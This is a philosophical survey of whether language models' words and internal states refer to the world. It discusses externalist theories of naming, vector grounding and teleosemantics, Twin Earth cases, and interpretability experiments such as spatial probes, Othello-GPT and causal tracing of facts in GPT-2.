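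Many other sentences raise the same problem. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" leaves open who was wearing whose glasses. "There is something in the boot" is about a car if the speaker is using British English and about footwear if she is using Canadian English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to unambiguous words. Any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, so the speaker's attitudes have to determine which language's conventions apply.

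On their account, the speaker needs only implicit attitudes and doesn't have to think about conventions. An implicit belief about a language consists of internal states that correspond to its expressions and reflect what those expressions mean. An implicit intention is a connection between an internal state and behaviour. Sita's "bat" means the mammal because her concept of the mammal led her to say it.

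Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that language models lack even implicit attitudes:

- The software that splits text into tokens aims at efficiency and often ignores the boundaries between meaningful units.
- "Bat" gets the same vector in both of its senses.
- Transformers can also process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the vectors marks them as standing for words.
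- Training only ever teaches a model to predict tokens.

They contrast this with a person who explains how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She remembers where the F train goes, while a model has stored only information about which tokens tend to occur together.

The claim about "bat" is true of the embedding but not of the activations, which depend on the surrounding text. Mandelkern and Linzen cite Coenen and colleagues, who found that the language model BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word fall into separate clusters for its different senses. A model with such clusters has different internal states for the two kinds of bat. If these states also affect what the model writes, it comes close to meeting the requirement that Hattiangadi and Schoubye set for Sita. Their objection that a set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations also applies to activity in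 a human brain, as the permutation argument shows. If they are right about what implicit attitudes are, researchers could find out by experiment whether models have them.

An externalist can also deny that meaning requires such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this alternative *weak deference*. On this view, a use of a word has its conventional meaning if the user acquired the word by interacting with a community that has used it with that meaning. They reply with Kripke's example of a man who names his pet aardvark "Napoleon". He acquired the name from people who used it for the emperor, but he doesn't use it to refer to the emperor. The example shows that acquiring a word from a community isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the user must also intend to conform to the community's use. The man intends to depart from earlier use, which a model without intentions does not, and that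 may be why his "Napoleon" doesn't refer to the emperor.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye acknowledge that model outputs seem meaningful and that people can acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from them. This is consistent with their conclusion, since people can also learn that a storm is coming from a falling barometer, which doesn't use language. They describe a model's "hallucinations" as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation. So when an editor finds an error in a biography that a chatbot wrote, the error, on their view, is in the text as interpreted in English, because the text itself contains no claims. This account of fact-checking is coherent, but it is hard to see what the editor would do differently if the biography were simply false.

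### Training in place of intention

Koch tries to satisfy Kripke's requirement while assuming that language models have no mental states. Once someone has learned a name, he thinks, she doesn't have to intend to use it the same way, as long as she doesn't intend to use it differently. People mostly use names automatically, without planning to conform.

Learning a name also requires something that connects the learner's future use to other people's past use. In people, this is usually the intention to refer to whoever the others refer to. Koch argues that training plays this role in a language model, because developers build the model to use words as they are used in the texts it learned from. Kripke required the intention in order to exclude cases like that of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. Such cases can't arise in a system that is unable to depart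 from established use in this way, even if it intends nothing. Koch acknowledges that someone could build an AI system that did depart from human usage. If a system replaced every place name it learned with another chosen at random, for example, the chain would presumably break.

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green objects that Koch considers explicit intentions and the absence of conflicting ones, but overlooks the possibility that a speaker might need an implicit intention. Suppose a woman who had mentioned Barack Obama several times told us that she had not intended to refer to anyone. We would begin to doubt that she had referred to him. This is some evidence that human speakers need a positive intention, but it doesn't settle what a model needs, because Koch allows that people and models may secure continuity of reference by different means.

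Green also denies Koch's claim that models use words "in just the same way" as their training texts. Models represent words as vectors, which is not obviously how people learn words. The texts may also record someone apologising, or describing a beach ball in front of her as red, and a model without perception or mental states can't do either in the same way. But Koch doesn't need such a close match, since Martha's word "Obama" refers to Obama even though she uses it very differently from his family.

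Training that preserves patterns of text should normally preserve reference too, because people's use of a name for a particular thing shapes the text around the name. But it may preserve the patterns without preserving reference when a name has more than one bearer. Green's example is a model whose training text uses "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and Aristotle Onassis, the shipping magnate. A mention of the four causes or of Jackie Onassis will usually show which man an output is about. Sometimes there may be no fact about which man it refers to, and Green considers this no worse than the ambiguity in ordinary speech.

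Green thinks there is an easier route to Koch's conclusion. He relies on J. L. Austin's notion of a *phatic act*, the act of uttering words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and grammar. Someone who knows no Swahili might say "Mbwa anabweka" ("The dog barks"). If the speaker is sensitive to the fact that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, he has performed a phatic act. His "mbwa" refers to dogs, and he may even have said something true without knowing what it was. Dust that happened to settle in the same shape would not form words at all. Language models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their standard meanings. Unlike a theory of baptisms, this argument also covers words like "every" and "or".

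However, sensitivity to grammar can't be enough for reference. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words have never stood for anything. The model would follow the language's patterns very well, but its words would have nothing to refer to. In Green's example, "mbwa" refers to dogs because Swahili speakers use it for dogs, and the person repeating it got it from them. The phatic act therefore depends on something like Kripke's chain to connect it to the right language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would ask what makes a model's string a use of Swahili, and grammar alone doesn't answer that question.

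### From names to kinds

Koch extends his argument to what the philosopher Christian Nimtz calls *paradigm terms*, words whose application depends on a relation to actual samples. For example, something is water if it is the same liquid as a given sample in the actual world. People can introduce such a word using samples and then pass it on as they pass on a name, so a model that can inherit "Obama" can inherit a paradigm term too. Paradigm terms include words for chemical and biological kinds, like "gold" and "tiger". Following Nimtz and the philosopher Sally Haslanger, Koch also includes words for social kinds, like "money" and "point guard", a position in basketball.

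Even for names, Kripke's theory has trouble when reference changes by accident. The British philosopher Gareth Evans gave the example of "Madagascar", which was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo took it to be the name of the island and passed it on, meaning to follow local usage. The chain of uses in Kripke's theory seems to lead back to the mainland, but the name now refers to the island. Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information speakers associate with it. Most of what people associate with "Madagascar" today comes from the island.

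Evans used "information" to mean beliefs and similar states, which Koch assumes that models don't have. To adapt the theory, Koch uses a method from Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They remove the features specific to human communication from existing externalist theories, to find a more general pattern that other kinds of creature could share. Koch suggests that the relevant information in a language model is statistical data about the words that surround a name. On this view, the name refers to the dominant source of the information that the people who wrote the training text associated with it.

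Cappelen and Dever consider this revision necessary because they think the standard theories suffer from "crippling anthropocentric biases". Mandelkern and Linzen instead think the standard theories apply to language models, at least at first sight. With this method, it is hard to know how much of the original theory to remove. A critic can say that the intention to follow earlier use is the essence of Kripke's account, so removing it changes the subject. The best defence is that the revised theory is right about the cases that motivated the original, including Martha and the aardvark. But those cases are all about people, so they can't show which features would still matter in a machine.

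### Consumers, functions and designers

Grindrod defends borrowed reference by distinguishing theories of how mental states get their content from theories of how words get theirs. Philosophers often ask whether language models satisfy a theory of mental content. Grindrod doubts that models trained only to predict words do, but thinks this is the wrong test, because we want to know whether a model's output is meaningful language. Theories of linguistic meaning address that question, and they allow a speaker to rely on a language that already exists.

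Grindrod applies two such theories. The first is Evans's later account of naming practices, which distinguishes *producers* from *consumers*. Producers of the name "Paris" have dealings with the city, recognise it and keep the name attached to it. Consumers know the name only from other people and can use it to refer, but they rely on producers to keep it attached to the city. Luke is a consumer of "Peano". As Grindrod applies the account, language models can be consumers but not producers.

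This fits a chatbot trained on text, but it may not fit every system built around a language model. In the Magpie example, the agent opens, edits and runs the program it named, so it seems to be a producer of that name if anyone is.

The second theory comes from the American philosopher Ruth Millikan. On her view, a word's function is the effect of its past uses that explains why speakers keep producing it and hearers keep responding to it as they do. People have kept using "Paris" partly because it reliably directs hearers' attention to Paris. A model's "Paris" descends from those earlier uses, so it can have the same function even if the model has no purposes of its own. Millikan's approach can also be applied to a model's internal states, but they would need a selection history separate from the word's.

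Millikan's theory also distinguishes the word "Paris" in a model's output from a pattern that looks like "Paris" but was made by wind in sand. People's success in using the word to talk about the city helps explain why it occurs in the model's output, since people wrote the training text to communicate. That success doesn't explain the pattern in the sand, which doesn't descend from earlier uses of the word. A sceptic can answer that a parrot's "Paris" also descends from human uses. An externalist can accept this and say that the parrot's word refers, while denying that the parrot is talking about Paris.

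Designers could supply the intention that a model lacks, as *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* proposes. They intend most chatbots to produce English, French or Japanese that people can understand. But they have never heard of most of the people and villages named in the training text, so they can only have a general intention that the model's names refer to whatever the writers of that text used them to refer to. This intention would satisfy something like Kripke's requirement on the model's behalf, but the writers' uses would connect each name to its bearer. Designers' intentions therefore work better as a supplement to a chain of uses than as a replacement for one.

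### Do any words refer?

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy reject the externalist picture for human language too. They are *internalists*, who explain meaning mainly by what happens in the minds of speakers and hearers. They agree that it matters a great deal whether a chatbot's outputs can be true or false. If "Peano taught in Bologna" has no content until someone interprets it, checking it becomes a dispute over how to interpret it.

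One of their objections is about scope. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss names and natural kinds, but it is unclear what thing in the world the history of "democracy", "love" or "mathematics" would lead back to. "Here" refers to the speaker's location, and a language model doesn't have one in the ordinary sense. Koch's extension to social kinds covers more words, but not all of them. An externalist can accept this limit, because a model's "Paris" could refer even if its "here" does not.

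Baggio and Murphy also argue that tokens are the wrong sort of thing to have a history of reference. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and nobody has used "lessness" to refer to anything. This objection seems weak. A typesetter assembles "Paris" from letters, none of which refers to Paris, and the printed name still refers to the city. Externalists care about whether the process reproduces whole words that people have used.

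Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection is that people, rather than words, refer, and that they do so by using words with certain intentions and a mental model of the world. Luke's text message and the ants' tracks give a reader the same kind of data. The difference, they argue, is that the reader suspects Luke meant something. They add that even if external facts help determine what a word refers to, facts about the speaker's mind determine which theory of reference is true of that word. For example, if what a Twin Earth speaker's "water" refers to depends on the local liquid, that would itself be due to how she is disposed to use the word.

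The comparison with the ants favours internalism less clearly than Baggio and Murphy suggest. A reader can be mistaken about whether anyone meant anything. Suppose she finds ant tracks that spell out a sentence about Peano and wrongly assumes that a friend wrote them. Her internal state is the same as it would be if the friend had written them, but she would withdraw her interpretation on learning about the ants. That suggests she was trying to be right about where the tracks came from. Baggio and Murphy also ask whether a model trained only on ant tracks that accidentally spelled English sentences would have any philosophical significance, and consider the answer obvious. An externalist can agree that the model's words would not refer, because no one had used its training text to refer to anything.

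Baggio and Murphy's claim about the speaker's mind is harder to answer. If our dispositions make our words depend on history, a system without such dispositions might produce the same words without that dependence. Baggio and Murphy believe that language models lack the mental structures that connect human language to the world, and they therefore suggest replacing reference with *aboutness*. On this view, a chatbot can't refer to electrons, but its summary of physics papers would be about electrons because the same sentences would be if a person had written them. People could still judge the summary true or false. This would give Mandelkern and Linzen much of what they want, since they asked whether a model's words refer, not whether the model itself does.

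### What history leaves to mechanism

If word history alone makes names refer, the answer to the constitutive question is no, as the Blockhead example illustrated. Koch's version qualifies this answer slightly, because it requires the system to preserve established use. But many different designs could meet that requirement, and no particular state inside the system has to stand for Paris.

Words with more than one history complicate this answer. One chain leads from "Paris" to the capital of France and another to the town in Texas, so something besides history must determine which place a given use of the word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi", which could be about a fruit or a bird. They point out that an interpreter can often tell which is meant from the surrounding words. She can also look at the model's vector for "kiwi", or check whether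 the model assigns a higher probability to the names of other birds.

They offer these as ways to disambiguate a word without relying on intentions, but this leaves open what makes one reading correct. Suppose a model writes only "They met in Paris", and its activations match those it normally has when discussing Paris, Texas. The sentence is ambiguous if only the text counts, but if the activations count, "Paris" refers to the Texan town. In that case a limited form of mechanistic grounding is true, because history determines which referents are available and an internal state selects one of them.

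We also usually don't need evidence from inside the model to tell what its words refer to. Such evidence would matter only when the surrounding text doesn't settle which bearer of a name is meant, or when we have reason to suspect that the model doesn't preserve ordinary usage.

The historical view leaves the explanatory question open. It explains why the name "Paris" was in the text the model learned from, but not how the model arrives at "Paris" instead of "Dallas" in the sentence about the Texas bus.

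## Internal representation as the basis of reference

The name "Paris" has the same history whether a photocopier or a language model prints it, but the two machines differ in what goes on inside them. One might think that a machine's words refer only if they come from internal states that are themselves about things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; journal version 2026) that a language model's internal states and outputs can be about the world outside language, whatever meaning people project onto them, even if the model has no senses or body.

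### Five kinds of grounding

The title adapts the name of an older puzzle. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to other entries, so the learner never learns what the words stand for. Harnad thought that the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules, were in the same position. He called this the *symbol grounding problem*. Language models compute with vectors instead, but the vectors still come from text, so the same worry applies to them, under the name *vector grounding problem*.

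"Grounding" has several meanings in this debate, and Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five:

- *Referential grounding* connects a representation to what it is about, such as "dog" to dogs.
- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects it to perceptual or motor representations in the same system, such as an image of a dog.
- *Relational grounding* connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- *Communicative grounding* is what two speakers achieve when they make sure that they understand "dog" in the same way.
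- *Epistemic grounding* connects it to stored information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. Harnad's own solution was sensorimotor, but an image of a dog is another representation, and something has to make it an image of dogs. If that something is its resemblance to dogs, then the resemblance connects it to the world, and we still need to know why that resemblance matters. Relations among words don't add anything, because the dictionary already contains them. Database entries need grounding too, and speakers can compare what they mean by "dog" only if they already mean something by it.

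*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu 2026) argues that the problem remains unsolved but agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters. Rhee agrees that relations among words are not enough, but adds that a language model could acquire referential grounding only through those relations. People's dealings with Paris leave patterns in their writing, and training turns those patterns into relations among vectors.

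### Information and function

Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for referential grounding from mainstream theories of how brains represent things:

1. The internal state carries causal information about something in the world.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke. But smoke doesn't represent fire, and smoke from a theatre's smoke machine doesn't misrepresent anything. The second condition allows for misrepresentation. On the theory of function that Coelho Mollo and Millière adopt, hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping it helped past animals survive, which is why hearts still exist. A heart that stops pumping still has that function but fails to perform it.

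According to *teleosemantics*, which applies this idea to representation, a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to carry information about. Grindrod illustrates this with the frog, which shoots out its tongue at flies and sometimes at specks of dirt. Frogs have the state that triggers the tongue because it helped their ancestors catch flies, so it represents a fly even when a speck sets it off, and the frog then *misrepresents* the speck. If the state instead represented whatever causes it, it would represent flies-or-specks and could never be wrong.

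A state can have this function and still be wrong most of the time. An animal's alarm state may go off at a hundred harmless shadows for every predator, because missing one predator could be fatal. Similarly, a language model that often makes false claims may still have states about the world. If a model writes that Paris lies on the Rhine, and the state behind the sentence has the function of tracking Paris, then something inside the model has failed to perform its function. The history of the word can also explain why the sentence is false, since "Paris" refers to Paris and Paris isn't on the Rhine. But it doesn't distinguish a fault in how the model tracks the city from a misprint.

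The best reason to include internal states in a theory of reference is that an account based only on the history of words isn't designed to identify the states that carry content, or to help predict what will happen when someone alters them. In a post about the published article, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good account of content for neural networks should do both, and should also separate content from mere correlation and explain error.

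One reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that the conditions are too easy to meet. Engineers tune the controller of an industrial oven until its internal states keep the temperature steady, and he asked whether those states would represent temperature in the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that they would. They claim only that some of a model's states have content, and deny that having content requires a mind, understanding or consciousness. They also think that quite simple organisms have states with content.

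### Why senses and bodies are not required

A language model trained only on text has no direct contact with Paris, but its training text is causally connected to the city because people who saw Paris or lived there wrote about it. Even word order often reflects the order of things, as in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici", where the verbs follow the sequence of events. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare the model to a person who has never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it because she learned about it from other people. She has direct contact with many other things, however, whereas all of the model's connections to the world run through people.

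Sensory input isn't sufficient for reference either. CLIP, a 2021 model, learned to match images with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this training gave its internal states the function of tracking anything beyond what the matching required. If every photograph of Paris in the training data had been captioned "Kyoto", training would have rewarded CLIP for matching those photographs with that caption.

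SayCan, a robot system from 2022, uses a language model to break an instruction into simple steps that the robot can carry out. The language model received no further training based on whether the robot succeeded, so giving it a robot body did not change what training had selected its states to do. Other systems, such as RT-2, take a model trained on text and images and train it further to control a robot. A state in such a model may persist because it helps the robot pick up the right cup, which can give the state a new function.

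### Which stages of training could give states a function

The information condition is fairly easy to meet. The function condition is harder, because *pre-training*, the first stage of a model's training, rewards the model only for predicting the next token. Prediction seemed to concern only relations between words, so in 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin doubted that a language model's outputs could be meaningful. He has since modified his view.

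Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system can perform one function by performing another. They call next-token prediction the model's *proximate* function, and allow that it may also have *ultimate* functions, such as describing the world accurately, which it performs by predicting tokens. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) offers a similar argument. People call a language model a token predictor, rather than just a number cruncher, because training rewarded it for predicting tokens. The same kind of reasoning may justify attributing further functions to it.

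Coelho Mollo and Millière's main evidence for an ultimate function is fine-tuning on human preferences. Suppose that judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred answers more probable and the others less so, while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. The judges assess accuracy against the world, so internal states that help the model give true answers persist because they carry information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière say the same of helpfulness, since an answer can help a user catch a train only if the train exists.

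Pre-training may already have produced a state that responds to Paris, and fine-tuning may leave it almost unchanged. The state can still have survived fine-tuning because it led to accurate answers, just as natural selection can preserve an organ without altering it.

Grindrod finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning should determine whether a model has content. Models were already impressive before fine-tuning, and it was their abilities that first made people wonder about content. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a system's impressiveness has little to do with whether its states are about anything. This is a fair answer, but they acknowledge that their best argument covers only those subjects on which fine-tuning rewarded accuracy.

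Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that pre-training alone can sometimes be enough for reference. There are far more ways to describe the world than facts to describe. Suppose a body of text says which river each of 500 cities is on, using 1,000 different phrasings for each city. A model could memorise all 500,000 sentences, or it could store 500 pairs of cities and rivers and 1,000 sentence patterns, 1,500 items in all. A model with limited capacity will do better with the second method, so training should favour internal states that stand for the facts the sentences describe. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is most plausible in narrow domains with strict rules. For example, the states of a model trained on records of a board game can come to track the position on the board.

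They also suggest that a prompt can set a task with a standard outside language. For example, it may pair colour words with the numbers that define each colour on a screen, and ask the model to continue. But such a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so calling this "selection" stretches the comparison with evolution and learning.

### Tracking the world or predicting text

Goldstein and Levinstein also think language models can meet the teleosemantic condition. In their view, the function of a set of weights depends on its role in reducing the *loss*, the number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. But a model can reduce the loss by tracking the text even where the text doesn't match the world.

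Suppose nine in ten training passages that name the river in Paris wrongly give the Rhine, and the rest give the Seine. Let p be the probability that a model assigns to "Rhine", with the remaining 1 − p going to "Seine". The loss for each passage is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual word, so the average loss is:

L(p) = −0.9 ln(p) − 0.1 ln(1 − p)

The average loss is lowest, at about 0.33, when p = 0.9. A model that gave the true answer, "Seine", a probability of 0.9 would have an average loss of about 2.08, so pre-training would push the model towards the falsehood. Unlike a frog, which would starve if it snapped at specks, a language model does not increase its loss by repeating an error that is common in its training text.

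A defender can reply that most text about rivers is accurate, so states that track rivers usually do reduce the loss. That is true, but storing facts compactly reduces the loss just as well for fiction. Thousands of passages place Sherlock Holmes in Baker Street, and a model will save capacity by having a state that stands for him. The states for Paris and Holmes would arise in the same way and for the same reason. They differ because the writing about Paris traces back to a real city, which is a matter of causal information. For the account to work, the selection history must tie the Paris state to the world, but it adds nothing that does this. Board games are a better case for the account because a record of legal moves can't depart from the rules of the game.

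Fine-tuning for accuracy does better than pre-training, since it can penalise the answer "Rhine" even when most of the training text supports it. However, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a pre-trained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. If the people rating the model's answers all thought that Paris was on the Rhine, they would reward that answer.

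This matters most when the judges answer from memory, because the reward then follows their beliefs. If they check a map before they choose, the reward depends on where the river is. When a robot is trained to pick up a cup, the reward depends even less on anyone's opinion. The objection also implies, awkwardly, that nothing has gone wrong inside a model that repeats its judges' mistakes, because its states correctly represent what the judges believe. Still, ordinary preference data probably contains judgments made from memory as well as checked ones, so one can't assume that every state it shapes has the function of tracking the world.

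### Paris or talk about Paris

A similar difficulty arises for each link in the chain from Paris to the model. Paris affects what people believe about it, their beliefs affect what they write, and their writing affects the model's activations. These activations carry information about every earlier link, so they might represent Paris or the way people write about it.

The two readings differ on what counts as a mistake. Suppose a museum in Paris closed after the model's training ended, and the model writes that it is open. The relevant state is inaccurate if it represents the museum, but accurate if it represents how the training text describes the museum.

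Changing the state wouldn't decide between these readings. Suppose researchers change it and the model starts naming Rome's river, mayor and metro lines. We would expect this whether the state went from representing Paris to representing Rome, or from representing talk about Paris to representing talk about Rome. The experiment would show which city is involved, but not whether the state represents the city itself or talk about it. The same choice arises for accounts based on shared structure, such as the one Iwan Williams examines.

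Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the traditional philosophical worries about whether content is determinate as misguided. They think we should judge a theory of content, like other scientific theories, by what it explains. But whether a state represents the city or talk about the city is scientifically important, because it determines which outputs show a fault in the model. Function is the only part of their account that could settle this. If fine-tuning preserved the state because it led to answers that judges had checked, its function favours the city. If the state exists only because of next-token prediction, the hypothesis that it represents talk about the city explains its selection at least as well.

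Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a conclusion close to the second reading by a different argument. Ruyant asks what a language model represents if we treat it as scientists treat their models, and answers that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that its makers have constructed. This claim is about the whole system and what people use it for, so a part of the system could still represent a city, much as a simulation of traffic reports might contain a component that tracks the traffic.

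There may also be no human word for what a state represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that content in language models is partly or wholly "alien", because their training is so unlike human life. A state that responds to Paris might track a grouping that is useful for prediction and includes most of Paris, some of French politics and a few perfumes. The word "Paris" in the output would then have a more precise referent than the state behind it.

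### From states to words

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that if internal states with content causally influence a model's outputs, those outputs are grounded in the world. This step needs more support before it can explain what a particular word refers to. A state about Paris helps a model complete "Paris lies on the" with "Seine", which refers to a river, and may also help it produce "croissant" or "the". Something has to pair each word with the right state, and the simplest candidate is the word's established use in English. But that use already pairs "Paris" with Paris, so once we rely on it, the internal state seems to contribute less to explaining reference.

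A system's internal states can also be about things it has no words for. A robot's controller might have a state that represents a cup, though it outputs only motor commands.

The reverse seems possible too. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to shorten a letter about her cat, Biscuit. Training can't have selected a state for tracking Biscuit, because no training text mentioned her, but the name in the shortened letter plausibly refers to the cat. A teleosemanticist can answer with another of Grindrod's examples, the dance by which a bee directs other bees to nectar. Features of the dance correspond to the nectar's location, and evolution favoured the whole system of correspondence. A bee can therefore indicate a flower bed that no bee had visited before she found it. Training may likewise have selected a general ability to keep track of whatever a prompt introduces, which would give the model's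 temporary state for Biscuit a function.

That answer works if the model keeps track of the cat. If the model merely copies the name from one line to another, it has no state about Biscuit for the name to depend on. Mandelkern and Linzen would still count the name as referring because of its history, and Grindrod also separates the meaning of a model's outputs from the content of its states. So either a model's words or its states might refer without the other doing so, and evidence that one refers isn't automatically evidence that the other does.

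### Two models with identical weights

Coelho Mollo and Millière test the role of history with two imaginary models. "Swamp LLM" is an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a trained model exactly. They say its states are about nothing, because nothing connects them to the world and no selection has given them a function. It would print the same sentences as the trained model, but there would be no basis for calling some of them correct. A backup of a trained model is different, because its parameter values come from training.

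In the thought experiment "Lucky Pre-Training", a model is only pre-trained but happens to end up with the same parameters as a model that was also fine-tuned. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that its states have whatever content pre-training can provide, but none that depends on fine-tuning. They therefore accept the kind of difference in content between identical models that Søgaard finds absurd.

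Both cases rely on an extraordinary coincidence in how a model got its parameters, but a version of Putnam's Twin Earth does not. Suppose that before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, writers on Earth and Twin Earth produced the same text, letter for letter. The writers on Earth were describing H₂O, and those on Twin Earth were describing XYZ. Engineers on each planet train a model on the local text, using the same design, starting values and order of passages. The two computers do the same arithmetic, so the models end up with the same weights and compute the same activations for any prompt.

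Under the two conditions for referential grounding, the models' states can still differ in content. The state that leads to "water" on Earth carries information about H₂O, and if its function is to track a liquid, that liquid is the one people on Earth wrote about. On Twin Earth, the liquid in both cases is XYZ. If a word's history determines its reference, the printed words differ in reference too. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever likewise deny that reference is determined "computationally", by how a symbol fits into a network's calculations.

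The difference has no effect on what either model prints, but it can affect whether the output is true. Suppose a user on each planet asks whether it is safe to pour water on a certain grey metal, and both models answer yes. Because H₂O makes the metal burst into flames and XYZ doesn't, the same answer, produced by the same activations, is false on Earth and true on Twin Earth.

One can avoid this verdict by taking the states to represent patterns in text. The two bodies of text have the same patterns, so the states would then have the same content. But if the states are about liquids, the models' internal mechanisms are not sufficient to determine which liquid. This doesn't refute Coelho Mollo and Millière, because in their account internal states are only part of what grounds reference, along with the causal chain that leads back to the liquid and the history of selection.

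Internal mechanisms might still be necessary. The twin models can't show whether they are, because their internals are the same and only their histories differ. We can instead keep the history fixed and vary the internals, as Grindrod does by contrasting a language model with a *bigram* model, which chooses each word based only on the word before it. Suppose both learn from the same text on Earth, and both print "water". On Millikan's theory, the word's past usefulness has to help explain why it appears there. Grindrod thinks it does for the language model, which has become sensitive to the factors that lead people to use the word, but not for the bigram model. If this is right, even a theory that bases meaning on the history of words requires a certain kind of processing.

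That requirement is weaker than requiring a state about water, because it concerns how the system chooses its words in general. It also seems too strong for words that a machine merely copies, since a photocopied name still refers. The argument that reference requires an internal state is strongest when a word's history leaves more than one possible referent, as with "Paris" in "They met in Paris". For an internal state to select one of them in a real model, the model would need separate states for the French city and the town in Texas, and those states would have to affect what it writes.

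## What experiments inside models show about reference

Researchers can record every activation in an open model, change any of them and run the model again. This lets them test whether the model has separate states for the two places called Paris, and whether those states affect what it writes.

Some of these experiments provide stronger evidence than others. If researchers record the activation at "Paris" in many texts and can tell from it which Paris each text is about, the information is *decodable*, but the model may not use it. If erasing the information makes the model's answers worse, that is evidence that the model was using it. The evidence is stronger if the researchers can predict how the answers will change. For example, they might correctly predict that replacing the activation with one from a text about Paris, Texas, will make the model name Texan roads without changing its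 answers about other places.

A state inside a model can play a stable role in how the model handles one entity without being *about* that entity. Experiments can establish the role directly, but the view that mechanisms ground reference also requires the state to be about the entity.

### Maps of places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world inside Llama-2, a family of open models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. They then fitted a *linear probe*, a grid of weights that turns an activation into a latitude and a longitude by multiplying and adding. If the rows of A are the activations and the rows of Y are the true coordinates, the probe is the grid W that minimises:

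‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term measures the probe's errors. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its examples. The probe achieved an R² of 0.91 for the largest model on places it had not seen. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The probe scored only 0.36 on places within New York City. Similar probes scored 0.84 for the years historical figures died and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books.

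The probe could get these scores even if the model recorded only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn each country's average position from the true coordinates. The map would then be in the probe, not the model. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out. They measured how often another place's predicted position was closer to a place's true position than its own predicted position was. This error was about 7% when the training examples included the country and 16% when they did not, while random guessing would give 50%. The probes put the missing countries in the right direction relative to other places, but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model has a spatial layout of its own, since groupings that don't follow borders could also produce this result.

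Other studies support the finding that the information is decodable. *More than Correlation* (2023) mapped cities from the activations of two other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used a more flexible probe on the smallest Llama-2 model and found structures for time and space in its activations for 29,503 dated works and 17,381 American places. But Gurnee and Tegmark warn that a successful probe doesn't imply that the model uses the information. They also found individual neurons that respond to place or time, and report that simple interventions confirmed their importance.

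Location is a property that several places can share. Two churches on the same square have almost the same coordinates, so the probe could hardly distinguish them. These results therefore don't identify a state with a stable role for Paris in particular. They also provide little evidence about ambiguous names. Gurnee and Tegmark added a hint that a place was in the United States or New York, to help with names like "City Hall", but the overall scores barely changed. If most of the names were unambiguous, though, a large effect on the few ambiguous ones might not show in the average.

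*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes stronger evidence from Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from only lists of moves like "E3, D3, C5". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained 64 probes on the model's activations, one for each square, and could read off the whole board with near-perfect accuracy. When they changed an activation so that a square read as empty instead of occupied, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. This shows that the model used the board information the probes decoded.

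Earlier researchers had looked for linear records of "black" and "white" discs and failed to find them. Nanda and colleagues looked instead for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and found them. A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers were looking for the wrong distinction.

### Tracing and editing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied what happens when a model completes a sentence about a particular thing. Their main subject was GPT-2 XL, which is small by present standards, with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran each sentence through it three times. With "The Space Needle is in downtown", for example:

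1. In the *clean* run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the *corrupted* run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less probable.
3. In the *restored* run, they add the same noise but put back one activation from the clean run.

If restoring one activation makes "Seattle" much more probable again, that activation carries information that matters to the answer. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward networks contributed much more than attention.

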